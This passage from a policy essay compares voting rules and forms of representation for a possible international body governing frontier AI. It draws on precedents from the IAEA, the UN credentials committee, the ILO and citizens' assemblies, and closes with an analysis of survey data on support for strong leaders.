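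Suppose that of 1,000 shares, 900 are ordinary shares with one vote each, 99 carry ten votes and one carries 1,000. The owner of that one share has 35 percent of the votes, more than the owners of all 900 ordinary shares. A government that refused the framework could earn profits but would have little say.

This grades votes by how a country treats AI, whatever its political system, but somebody still has to judge whether the country has kept to the framework. Citizens would also lose access to the stronger shares if their government refused the framework, even when they had no way to change its decision. Obstruction is a smaller problem, since the host government could still stop a company from developing or selling something unsafe. The model does less to prevent repression, because shareholders want sales and an interior ministry may buy a lot. Votes would also depend on wealth, which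 favours Gulf monarchies with large investment funds over most poor democracies. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but replies that a purely American project would leave out about 96 percent of humanity.

### Small boards

A board can meet and decide faster than 193 governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a board of 35 countries. The outgoing board picks 13 of them, mainly for their nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* gives each country on the board one vote and requires a two-thirds majority for the budget but only a simple majority for most decisions.

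The IAEA board's dispute with Iran is a useful test of voting rules because Russia and China both have seats and both support Iran. In June 2024 the board censured Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites (The Iran Primer, *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*). A year later it formally found Iran in breach of its obligations (UN Geneva, 2025). It demanded full compliance in November 2025 (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*) and told Iran in June 2026 to declare its remaining enriched uranium (Oman Observer, *IAEA board passes resolution*, 2026). In September 2026 it referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Gulf News, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*).

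| Board decision on Iran | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censure (June 2024) | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| Finding of breach (June 2025) | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| Demand for full compliance (November 2025) | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| Demand to declare uranium stocks (June 2026) | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| Referral to the Security Council (September 2026) | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Russia and China voted against all five resolutions, and no more than one other member ever joined them. Governments that did not want to confront either side abstained, and the resolutions passed. All five would have failed if the board had required two-thirds of all its members, or 24 votes, but they would easily have met a threshold of two-thirds of those voting yes or no.

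The resolutions did not bring inspectors back. Iran responded to the June 2025 finding by announcing a new enrichment site, according to Michigan Public's *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility* (2025). It responded to the November resolution by cancelling an agreement on resuming inspections. The votes were not the only obstacle to inspections, because inspectors lost access to the main sites when Israel and the United States attacked those sites in June 2025.

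The Security Council could have added pressure, but eight days after the referral, Russia and China vetoed an American draft that had 11 of the 15 votes, as Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*. The draft would have extended the mandate of a panel of experts on Iran, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Russia, China veto US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council* (2026). In late October the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, was still asking Iran for access, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*. If an AI board relied on the Security Council for enforcement, Russia, China or the United States could veto that enforcement.

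Choosing the board's members is also difficult, and later attempts to change the membership rarely succeed. VCDNP (2026), a history from a Vienna research centre, covers repeated proposals to change the IAEA's board seats in the 1970s and 1980s under headings such as "Consultations Without End". IAEA members agreed in 1999 to enlarge the board to 43 seats, but the amendment had still not taken effect in 2024, when the IAEA was urging governments to accept it.

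*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) suggests a small core group for the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. This group would deal with the governance of advanced AI and consist of countries with strong AI industries, expertise or regulation. Its 16 possible members are the European Union and 15 countries, including the United States, China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Leading companies could attend, perhaps as observers. The host could invite many more countries to a second track on using AI in the public interest.

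V-Dem classifies four of the 15 countries as autocracies (China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates), so the proposal doesn't exclude countries for being authoritarian. It would leave out most authoritarian governments because they have little AI industry, and it would also leave out every country in Africa and Latin America. The core group would choose the hosts and set the agenda for its own track, which would give its members influence, but it would not cast binding votes on AI. Countries outside the group would lose a chance to be heard early.

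### Regime tests and suspension

The criteria for joining the Human Rights Council have little effect, partly because other governments judge the candidates and have reasons to avoid a quarrel. A test is easier to apply if it depends on an event that everyone can see. The African Union, many of whose members are autocracies, suspends governments that take power in a coup. Between 2020 and 2023 it suspended Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon. It has generally not suspended governments that stay in power by rigging elections. The Union also still has to decide whether an event counts as a coup. In 2021 it chose not to suspend Chad after a military council led by the dead president's son took over.

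Exclusion can also hurt the people it is meant to help. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine. Russians then lost the right to complain to the European Court of Human Rights about anything their government did after September of that year.

It may be better to suspend a government's vote and leave its duties in place. IAEA members that fall too far behind on their dues lose their vote but still have to admit inspectors. Unpaid dues kept one board member out of the September 2026 vote on Iran, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*. That test is easy to apply from payment records. An AI body could use tests that are nearly as simple, such as suspending the vote of a government that refuses inspectors or helps a developer hide an incident.

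These tests would mostly help against obstruction and cheating. They would help less against repression, because a government can jail bloggers and still pay its dues on time. To protect exiles and journalists, the body could also cut off any government that used the body's shared warnings to pursue them. That would again require a judge, but the judge would assess a single request rather than a whole political system.

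### Experts and expiry dates

Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties use scientific assessments to decide whether to change the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, and the secretariat circulates proposed changes at least six months before the meeting. A government can still vote no, but it has to do so in public and against the evidence. A six-month notice period may be too slow for AI.

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would give experts more power. The head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the limit on training runs if waiting would create a security risk. Any member of the executive council could then veto the change. An opponent would therefore have to cancel the change openly after it took effect, and couldn't block it by delaying a meeting. But the United States or China, the treaty's founders, could cancel a limit that hurt its own companies.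 Experts offer less protection against repression unless they also check governments' requests, for example before companies act on a government's report that an exiled blogger is a hacker.

An expiry date ends a power unless members renew it. This is a good safeguard for powers over individuals, such as an order to keep users' conversations, because supporters of the power have to win a new vote every few years. It works badly for safety limits, since opponents only need to block renewal, as Russia did with the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea. Governments may also disagree about whether a measure has expired. In October 2026 Russia argued that the Security Council had no basis for discussing Iran's nuclear programme because the resolution on the 2015 nuclear deal had expired a year earlier. Western members disagreed, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad.

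Expiry dates can also ease the trade-off between making measures too easy to pass and too easy to block. A treaty could let 97 states impose a pause of 90 days and require 129 to extend it. A bare majority could then act in an emergency without 65 states blocking it, but couldn't keep the pause in force for years. A majority could still harass one country's developers with a new pause every few months, so the treaty would also have to limit repeat pauses.

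### One proposal under six rules

Suppose states vote on a rule that every developer of frontier AI must report serious incidents and be able to shut its systems down. A government could abuse either requirement, by counting criticism of its leader as an "incident" or by ordering chatbots shut down during protests, as Iran did with the internet in 2019. A safe rule would keep users' identities out of the reports and let only the developer shut its systems down.

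Some voting rules depend on population or computing power. The UN estimated that in 2025 India had about 1.46 billion people and China 1.42 billion. Together they had 35 percent of the world's 8.23 billion people, just over the third needed to block a decision that requires two-thirds of the world's population. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified was in the United States and 15 percent in China. Those shares are rough because it had identified only a minority of the world's total.

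The table assumes that every member votes. The leading AI countries are the 15 that Velasco and colleagues suggest. The last column shows how much support from other countries V-Dem's 87 autocracies would need to pass a harmful rule.

| Voting rule | Needed to pass | Who can block | Help autocracies need to pass a harmful rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 129 of 193 states | Any 65 states | 42 other states |
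| Votes by population | Two-thirds of the world's people | India and China together | None |
| Votes by computing power | Two-thirds of computing power | The United States alone | The United States |
| Double majority, by states and computing power | 116 states (60%) and 60% of computing power | The United States alone, or any 78 states | 29 other states, including the United States |
| Double majority, by groups of states | 8 of the 15 leading AI countries and 90 of the other 178 | Any 8 of the 15, or any 89 of the others | 4 of the 15 and 7 of the others |
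| Regime test, admitting V-Dem's 85 democracies | 57 members | Any 29 members | They have no votes |

Weighting votes by population is the most equal rule for individuals, at least on paper, but it gives the least protection against repression. By V-Dem's figures, authoritarian governments could pass anything on their own, though not if India were counted as a democracy. Population weighting can also let a few large countries block proposals. The European Union, which weights votes partly by population, reduces this problem by requiring at least four member governments to oppose a proposal to block it. Under the same condition, India and China would need two more countries to block the incident rule.

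The General Assembly's vote on military AI in December 2025 gives a rough idea of who might use these powers. The resolution had 167 supporters, and the ten states that voted no or abstained have about 9 percent of the world's people. If states voted the same way on the incident rule, it would pass under one state, one vote, under population weighting, under the double majority by groups and in the body of democracies. It would fail under both rules that count computing power, because the United States voted no. A binding rule would lose some of those supporters, since the resolution only asked states to continue discussions.

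The double majority by groups protects best against obstruction. Authoritarian governments would have 4 of the 15 votes in one group and 83 of 178 in the other, too few to block a proposal in either, and the United States couldn't block one alone. If the number of authoritarian governments is at the top of V-Dem's range, however, they would have about 96 votes in the larger group, enough to block a proposal. The rule offers less protection against harmful proposals that some democracies support, such as keeping conversations for criminal investigations. The United States is also unlikely to join a body in which eight countries from its own group and 90 others could bind its companies.

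The regime test keeps authoritarian governments from voting on either kind of proposal. Before the first vote, though, somebody would have to decide whether the 21 small states that V-Dem's table omits pass the test, and whether to accept the table's classification of India. China's developers would also have no duty to report an incident to a body that their government couldn't join.

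## Could peoples be represented instead of their governments?

Quotas, double majorities and suspensions limit what a government can do with its vote, but the government still casts it. Some philosophers and campaigners would prefer to change who casts it, so that Myanmar's vote would belong to its people rather than to the generals who seized power in 2021. This would remove the objection that a vote for every country empowers authoritarian governments, if there were a way to decide who speaks for a people when its government does not.

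### Rawls's peoples

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the idea its best-known form in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He wanted the parties to international law to be peoples rather than states, which theorists had usually described as pursuing power and claiming the right to go to war for it. A people in his sense shares political institutions and a wish to live under them. It is willing to offer other peoples fair terms and to keep to them if the others do.

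Rawls worked out those terms with a thought experiment in which representatives of liberal peoples choose principles without knowing how large, rich or strong their own people is. He thought they would agree, among other things, to keep treaties, stay out of each other's affairs, honour human rights and help societies that lack the means to run decent institutions. They would also set up joint bodies, including a "Confederation of Peoples" with a role like the UN's.

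Rawls admitted what he called decent peoples as well as democracies, and he invented one, Kazanistan, as an illustration. Only Muslims can hold high office there, but the state tolerates other religions, does not attack its neighbours and has judges who apply the law in good faith. The government must consult representatives of every group in society, and officials must give dissenters a reasoned answer. Kazanistan would count as an autocracy under V-Dem's criteria because nobody can vote the rulers out, yet Rawls would give it an equal place.

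Rawls would leave out "outlaw states", which are aggressive or violate human rights, and "benevolent absolutisms", which respect most rights but give their people no part in political decisions. He named no real country as decent, so it is hard to say how many of the UN's 87 autocracies would qualify. Rwanda, whose government tortures opponents, would not. In practice, his scheme would still judge countries by their regimes, though it would require less than free elections, and in a country like his fictional Kazanistan the government would still speak for the people.

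Charles Beitz, an American political theorist, objected in 2000 that Rawls should have started from individuals rather than peoples. Beitz argued that how individuals fare matters most in the end, and that terms that suit a people as a whole can be bad for many of its members. For example, the rulers of Rawls's imaginary Kazanistan might sign an AI treaty that let each government decide what a chatbot may say about religion, with no guarantee that the country's religious minorities had been consulted.

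Allen Buchanan, who later worked with Robert Keohane to develop the standard of legitimacy based on democratic consent, made a different criticism the same year. He called Rawls's theory a set of rules for a vanished world, in which each people was self-sufficient and politically united. Real countries depend on a global economy whose rules shape their prospects, and many contain groups that fight over who belongs and who should rule. Frontier AI illustrates the first point, because a decision in California can change life in Kenya however well Kenyans govern themselves. The second point is a bigger problem for representing peoples, because a divided population has no obvious single representative.

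### Who speaks for a country at the UN

The UN faces a practical version of this problem every year. Each delegation to the General Assembly must bring credentials, which are a letter of appointment from its head of state, head of government or foreign minister. The Assembly created a committee in 1947 to check these credentials. The American Society of International Law's *Representation of Member States at the United Nations* describes how that committee became the first to choose between rival governments.

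In 1950 both Communists and Nationalists claimed to represent China. The UN's lawyers proposed seating whichever government had effective authority over the territory and the obedience of most of the population. The General Assembly preferred to judge each case by the principles of the UN Charter, which in practice left it free to decide as it liked. It kept the Nationalists in China's seat until 1971, although they governed little more than Taiwan. In 1974 it rejected the credentials of South Africa's apartheid government and shut its delegates out. But it went on seating the Khmer Rouge, who were responsible for well over a million deaths, after Vietnam drove them from power in Cambodia in 1979. Refusing to seat the government in control of a country has therefore not always favoured its people.

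The committee can also put off the decision, which favours whoever held the seat before. Under the Assembly's rules, a delegate whose credentials are in dispute keeps the seat, with full rights, until the Assembly decides.

Kyaw Moe Tun has kept Myanmar's UN seat since the army overthrew the government that appointed him, because the General Assembly has put off deciding who should hold it. He now represents the National Unity Government, formed after the coup by politicians elected in 2020. The Assembly first deferred the decision in December 2021, without a vote, according to UN News' *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats*. It did so again in December 2025, according to BNI's *UN General Assembly keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun as Myanmar's UN representative*.

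In September 2026 Myanmar's military regime announced that it had revoked Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun's status. It wants to replace him with Aung Thurein, a former colonel, according to DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar's seat at the United Nations* (2026). The UN Credentials Committee agreed without a vote to leave Kyaw Moe Tun in place, a decision that DVB's Burmese service dates to 18 November, and he kept the seat when the General Assembly met on 2 December. The committee's members are China, Russia, the United States, the Bahamas, Belgium, Benin, Jamaica, Uganda and Vanuatu. It meets in private and seldom gives reasons, so outsiders don't know why China and Russia didn't insist on the regime's nominee.

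In a statement published in Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), 191 civil society organisations welcomed the decision and called the ambassador the true voice of Myanmar's peoples. But they added that the UN seat does not protect civilians from airstrikes or forced conscription. Military airstrikes killed at least 100 people in the two weeks before the decision, according to DVB.

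Even the National Unity Government leaves out part of Myanmar's population. It bases its claim on the 2020 election, in which most of the Rohingya minority could not vote. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in 2016 and 2017. The army carried out the killings, but an elected government was in office, and its leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, defended the country before the court in 2019. Myanmar closely matches the kind of divided population Buchanan had in mind.

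UN bodies have not always agreed on who represents Myanmar. In 2021 the Human Rights Council and the UN's economic commission for Asia dealt with the junta's envoys while the General Assembly was still listening to Kyaw Moe Tun. The Council then left Myanmar's place empty, and the International Court of Justice accepted the junta's lawyers. Just Security's *The people of Myanmar need to be heard not ostracized* criticised both choices, because the empty place denied the Burmese any representation and accepting the lawyers lent the generals legitimacy. A new AI body would also have to choose who represents Myanmar, and it could decide differently from the Assembly.

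Afghanistan shows how weak this kind of representation can become. The Taliban say they are entitled to the country's UN seat because they control all of its territory. Nasir Ahmad Faiq, a diplomat of the republic that fell in August 2021, told the Security Council in September 2026 that controlling territory does not amount to political legitimacy (Infobae, *Talibanes denuncian que su exclusión del asiento afgano en la ONU*, 2026). In November the Taliban still did not have the seat, and only Russia had recognised their government (VOA, *Afghanistan marks 80 years at U.N. as Taliban are denied country's seat*).

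The UN made the same choice after the Taliban first took Kabul in 1996, but the ousted government was still fighting in the north then. Faiq has no such government behind him. He says he speaks especially for Afghan women and girls, and he is very probably closer to their wishes than the Taliban are, but no Afghan can instruct him or vote him out. In September 2026 Afghanistan missed the Assembly's annual debate for the sixth year in a row. Faiq said his speech clashed with another event, according to Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year*.

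An exiled diplomat could vote on an AI treaty but could not carry it out. If Kyaw Moe Tun accepted a rule against using AI to track dissidents, Myanmar's army would ignore it. Seating such diplomats also depends on an armed takeover that leaves the previous government's envoy in place. More than 50 governments recognised Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's president in 2019, but Nicolás Maduro's diplomats kept the country's UN seat. Nearly all of the UN's autocracies have no rival delegate who could take the seat.

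### A parliament for the world

Richard Falk and Andrew Strauss, two American scholars of international law, proposed a directly elected global assembly in *Toward Global Parliament* (2001). A group of 20 or 30 countries, from different regions and at different levels of wealth, would create it by treaty, and others could join later. At first it would have little more than the power to advise, but Falk and Strauss expected its influence to grow because governments find it hard to ignore elected representatives. The European Parliament is an encouraging precedent. National parliaments appointed its members until the first direct elections in 1979, and it now shares the power to pass most EU laws.

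The Campaign for a UN Parliamentary Assembly, which began in 2007, has a slower plan. The General Assembly would create the new assembly as an advisory body, which it can do by an ordinary decision, without amending the Charter or getting the Security Council's approval. National parliaments would at first send some of their own members, and each country could switch to direct elections when it was ready. Large countries would get more seats than small ones, but fewer per person. The European Parliament and the Pan-African Parliament have both endorsed the idea, but the General Assembly has not acted on it.

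The campaign's plan would help most in countries such as Türkiye, whose parliament has a large opposition. A Turkish delegation could include members who vote against their government, which never happens in the General Assembly. China's National People's Congress has no opposition to send, and its members would vote as the Communist Party told them to. Because seats would depend partly on population, the plan would probably also give authoritarian governments more weight than they have in the General Assembly.

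Direct elections would replace government-appointed delegates, but only where governments allowed a fair vote. A parliament founded by only those countries would leave most of humanity unrepresented, much as a coalition of democracies would.

### Seats for workers, patients and exiles

Another approach gives votes to other representatives as well as governments. The International Labour Organization has done this since 1919. Each country sends four delegates to the annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The delegates vote individually, so the workers' delegate can vote against the government. A new labour treaty needs two-thirds of the votes cast.

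At the International Labour Organization's annual conference, each government nominates its country's workers' delegate after agreeing on the choice with the most representative unions. In China that means the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party controls. Rival organizations can complain to a credentials committee, as Venezuela's main business association has repeatedly done over the employers' seat, and the conference can reject a delegate by a two-thirds vote. This procedure can catch a government that passes over an independent union for a compliant one, but it can do much less where the government has allowed no independent unions to form.

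Some of these seats bypass governments. The board of the Global Fund, which pays for the treatment and prevention of AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has 20 votes, half for donors and half for the countries and communities that receive its help. Non-governmental organisations and people affected by the diseases hold three votes in the second half, and their own networks choose who fills them. A motion needs two-thirds of each half. If everyone votes, four members of either half can block a decision, so the three need only one government in their half to join them. An AI body could reserve votes for journalists or exiles in the same way. These votes would be useful against repression because they could help to block a surveillance rule without winning a majority.

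The nearest precedent for exiled oppositions comes from decolonisation. In 1976, while South Africa still ruled Namibia, the General Assembly recognised SWAPO, an armed independence movement, as the "sole and authentic" representative of the Namibian people and let it attend as a non-voting observer. SWAPO won Namibia's first free election in 1989, so the choice looks sound in hindsight, but it shut out every other Namibian party in the meantime.

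Exiles can also hold their own elections. In May 2024 opponents of Alexander Lukashenko, the ruler of Belarus, organised an online vote for their Coordination Council. Fewer than 7,000 people took part, from a country of about nine million, and the Belarusian authorities had opened criminal cases against the candidates. Under that kind of threat, low turnout is poor evidence of how many Belarusians support Lukashenko, but it still leaves the Council with a weak claim to vote on the country's behalf.

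### Choosing by lottery

Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lottery rather than by election or appointment. Organisers invite many people at random, then draw members from those who accept so that the group matches the population by age, sex, region and education. The members hear experts, discuss the question for days or weeks, and make recommendations. Landemore (2023) cites an OECD count of close to 600 such bodies.

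Taiwan used the method for an AI problem in 2024, when fraudsters were filling social media with deepfake advertisements. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, describes it in a transcript on archive.tw. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers to ask for ideas, then chose a group of 447 that matched the population. They met at tables of ten, and an idea went forward only if its supporter persuaded the rest of the table.

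France's Citizens' Convention for Climate had 150 members, who met over seven long weekends and wrote 149 proposals. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an advocate's essay, claims that the government has since put more than 60 percent of them into effect. In early 2021, however, the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass their proposals on "without filter", then rejected or weakened several. The essay also reports that ten panels brought together about 2,000 people from across the European Union. This is good evidence that selecting people by lottery can work across languages and borders, at least among democracies.

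In 2021, volunteers and researchers tried to represent the world's people directly through the Global Assembly. It chose 100 points on a map by lottery, with densely populated places more likely to come up. Local organisations near each point found several willing people, often by approaching them in the street or at home. From this pool of 675 candidates, a second lottery chose 100 members who matched the world's population by sex, age and region, and who varied in education and views on climate change. Local hosts supplied internet connections and interpreters.

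The members met online for 68 hours over about eleven weeks and wrote a declaration, which the organisers presented at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. António Guterres praised the project, but the declaration had no formal place in the negotiations and no visible effect on their outcome. The project did show that farmers and shopkeepers on several continents could discuss a technical subject together, and that organising this takes many months.

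A world assembly of 100 members represents humanity much better than it represents countries. Under the 2021 method, a country of ten million people has only about an 11 percent chance of getting a member. This design would therefore not give every state a say unless the lottery reserved places for small countries at the expense of large ones.

The number of members also affects accuracy. Suppose 55 percent of the world's people favour a pause in AI training. A random group of 100 would fail to produce a majority for it nearly one time in five. With 1,000 members, the risk falls below one in a thousand. Deliberation may change people's minds, as it is meant to, but a second small assembly with different members could easily reach a different result.

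### Landemore and Tang's proposal

In September 2026 Landemore and Tang applied the idea to the speed of AI development (Landemore and Tang (2026), *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*). They began by noting that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just said that developers should set a safer pace, yet neither could safely slow down alone. The companies are racing each other within a larger race between Washington and Beijing, which American companies and officials use as an excuse to avoid regulation.

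Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them hold their positions, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag but will settle for a hare if he doubts that the others will stay. On this account, the hunters will cooperate if they trust each other, without anyone forcing them.

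A slowdown can require a lot of trust among developers. Suppose there are five, all must hold back for the slowdown to work, and each is 90 percent likely to do so. A developer that holds back has only a 66 percent chance that the other four will too. If racing alone is worth more than about two-thirds of what a shared slowdown is worth, the developer should race. If each is instead 98 percent likely to hold back, the chance that the other four do so rises to 92 percent, and holding back becomes the better choice in most cases.

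According to the essay, this reassurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which provides some verification. But a rival government has little reason to believe evaluators whom the companies brought in and who apply the companies' own thresholds. The essay's proposed witness is a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the developers and national governments.

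The essay's argument requires that people believe the assembly, but the assembly need not give orders. Landemore and Tang call the way out "not coercion but an assurance mechanism". The selection method follows from their earlier work. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argued for random selection. In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore described the ideal as in-person meetings in as many countries as possible, leading to a global assembly and preferably accompanied by local referendums, but she doubted there was time for it.

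The argument depends mostly on the comparison with a stag hunt, which may be wrong for governments. A stag hunter who knows that the others will stay doesn't want to leave. But if a government believes that a lead in AI would give it lasting dominance, as in the scenario in which the first project to build AGI becomes a world government, proof that its rival had paused would give it a reason to speed up. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. Officials who expect the lead to be permanent, or who doubt the danger, will not agree, and a credible witness cannot change their minds on either point.

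Even in a real stag hunt, it is unclear what an assembly would add to good inspectors. Its members could not tell from a visit whether a data centre was secretly training a model, so they would have to rely on experts. They could then judge whether those experts were independent and whether the agreed pace was acceptable. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides the work in a similar way. It considers assemblies very well suited to judging which values matter and how much risk a society will bear. It sees their slowness as an advantage on such questions, which do not usually involve an urgent technical incident.

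Kevin Frazier, an American legal scholar who discussed the subject with Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026), has a plan that would put more pressure on companies but represent only Americans. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans. After three months of training, they would select three "constitutions", the documents that set out the values a model should follow. Developers, researchers and any group with 100,000 signatures could submit one. Companies would not have to adopt any of the three, but the federal government would buy only from those that did. The council's influence would thus depend on the government's budget.

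No world assembly on frontier AI appears to have met yet. Democracy Without Borders reported plans to launch a permanent global citizens' assembly at a UN summit in September 2024, but the summit did not create one. The nearest exercise may be an online forum that the American company Meta ran with Stanford University in October 2024, in which people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Türkiye discussed how AI agents should behave. Meta chose the subject and decided what to do with the answers.

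### A lottery in a closed country

An assembly of 100 people drawn in proportion to population would have about 17 members from China, and about 74 of its members would live under governments that V-Dem classes as autocracies. Representing peoples instead of governments therefore fails if the members living under autocracies cannot take part freely.

Somebody has to run the lottery inside each country. The 2021 assembly relied on local organisations, and in China foreign bodies need official approval even to conduct a survey. The government could refuse, or allow the draw and replace inconvenient names. It might also allow an honest draw if the question didn't threaten it. In 2005 the Chinese township of Zeguo invited randomly chosen residents to rank 30 building projects, with advice from the American political scientist James Fishkin, and officials then funded the projects that the residents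 liked best. Neither building projects nor the etiquette of AI agents, which Saudis discussed in Meta's forum, threatens a government's hold on power, but a debate on whether police may use AI to find dissidents could.

Assembly members would also have to be willing to say what they think. In 2019 the political scientists Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg asked some Chinese survey respondents directly whether they supported the regime. They gave others a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, which hides each person's answer. Comparing the two suggested that direct questions overstated support by about 25 percentage points. Assembly members would speak in front of others for weeks, with far less protection than anonymous respondents.

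It would be tolerable for some members to obey their governments. If a quarter of the 74 members from autocracies voted as their governments wanted, those governments would control about 18 votes in 100, compared with the 45 percent they hold in the General Assembly. They would control a larger share than in the General Assembly only if more than about three-fifths of those members followed orders. Nobody knows what the proportion would be, and it would surely be higher in North Korea than in India.

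Members could face reprisals from their governments. In September 2013 Chinese police detained the activist Cao Shunli at Beijing airport as she left for human rights training in Geneva. She fell gravely ill in custody and died the following March. Organisers could hide members' names or fly members abroad for the meetings, but they would still have families at home. Anonymity would also make it harder for outsiders to check that the members were real people chosen at random, and their credibility depends on that. Drawing members from emigrants would be safer, but emigrants often differ from the people who stayed.

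A government can influence an assembly's members without threatening them by controlling what they hear. An assembly needs interpreters, discussion leaders and expert speakers, and in a closed country most organisations able to supply them answer to the state. The International Labour Organization has the same problem with state-controlled unions. An assembly could reduce the problem by mixing members from different countries in sessions with shared briefings, so that a member from Minsk hears the same experts as a member from Lisbon.

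Someone also has to act on the assembly's result, and a government that rejects the UN's authority over AI is unlikely to accept that of 100 strangers. One way around this is to give the assembly a role inside AI companies. In the article published by Democracy Without Borders, Landemore recalled a proposal she and the philosopher John Tasioulas had made for OpenAI, whose board was meant to put humanity first. A citizens' assembly chosen from all over the world would join or replace the board's appointed members. This would give people in closed countries real decision rights over one American developer, and their governments could not use those rights to demand anything. The plan would need OpenAI's consent and would not cover its competitors.

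### Do the world's people want strong leaders?

A deeper objection is that the people themselves might choose badly. Forethought supports this objection with a survey of 24 countries, in which 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, only 31 percent thought so.

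The survey is almost certainly one that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, carried out in spring 2023. Pew asked people to rate several ways of governing their own country, including military rule and a strong leader who can make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts. Pew usually reports medians, the figure for the middle country when all are ranked. The median share who approved was 26 percent for a strong leader, 15 percent for military rule, and about 31 percent for at least one of the two.

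The 64 percent therefore can't be a median. It is close to the average weighted by population, which India dominates because it has about two-fifths of the 24 countries' combined population and 85 percent of its respondents approved of one or both systems. If the 64 percent is weighted this way, the average for the other 23 countries is roughly 49 percent. The 31 percent for likely coalition members is probably also a weighted figure, with the United States counting heavily, and it matches Pew's median for all 24 countries only by coincidence.

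Weighting by population is a fair choice for Forethought's purpose, since a global democracy would count people rather than countries. But it makes the headline figure depend heavily on one country. Support was higher in middle-income countries than in rich ones under any way of counting, though the size of the gap is not settled.

The survey is a poor guide to the people most relevant to the objection, because Pew did not poll in China, Russia or any other country without multiparty elections. It also doesn't show that people who like the idea of a strong leader want to give up democracy. A median of 77 percent approved of representative democracy, so many respondents must have approved of both.

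Answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Afrobarometer, a research network that polls in 39 African countries, asks whether people would accept abolishing elections and parliament so that the president could decide everything. In its 2021 to 2023 surveys, about 80 percent rejected that, and about two-thirds rejected military rule. Pew asks about a strong leader who is free of parliament and the courts, but people can still imagine voting him out.

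None of these surveys asked about AI. Someone who wants a strong president might still refuse to let that president's police read their conversations with a chatbot, and someone who values elections might accept such surveillance to catch criminals, as several democracies did in the cybercrime talks. The best reason to expect citizens chosen by lottery to vote differently from their governments is that surveillance gives rulers power over their critics, while citizens who vote for it may be watched themselves. Nobody has tested whether they would vote differently in a country where answering could be dangerous.
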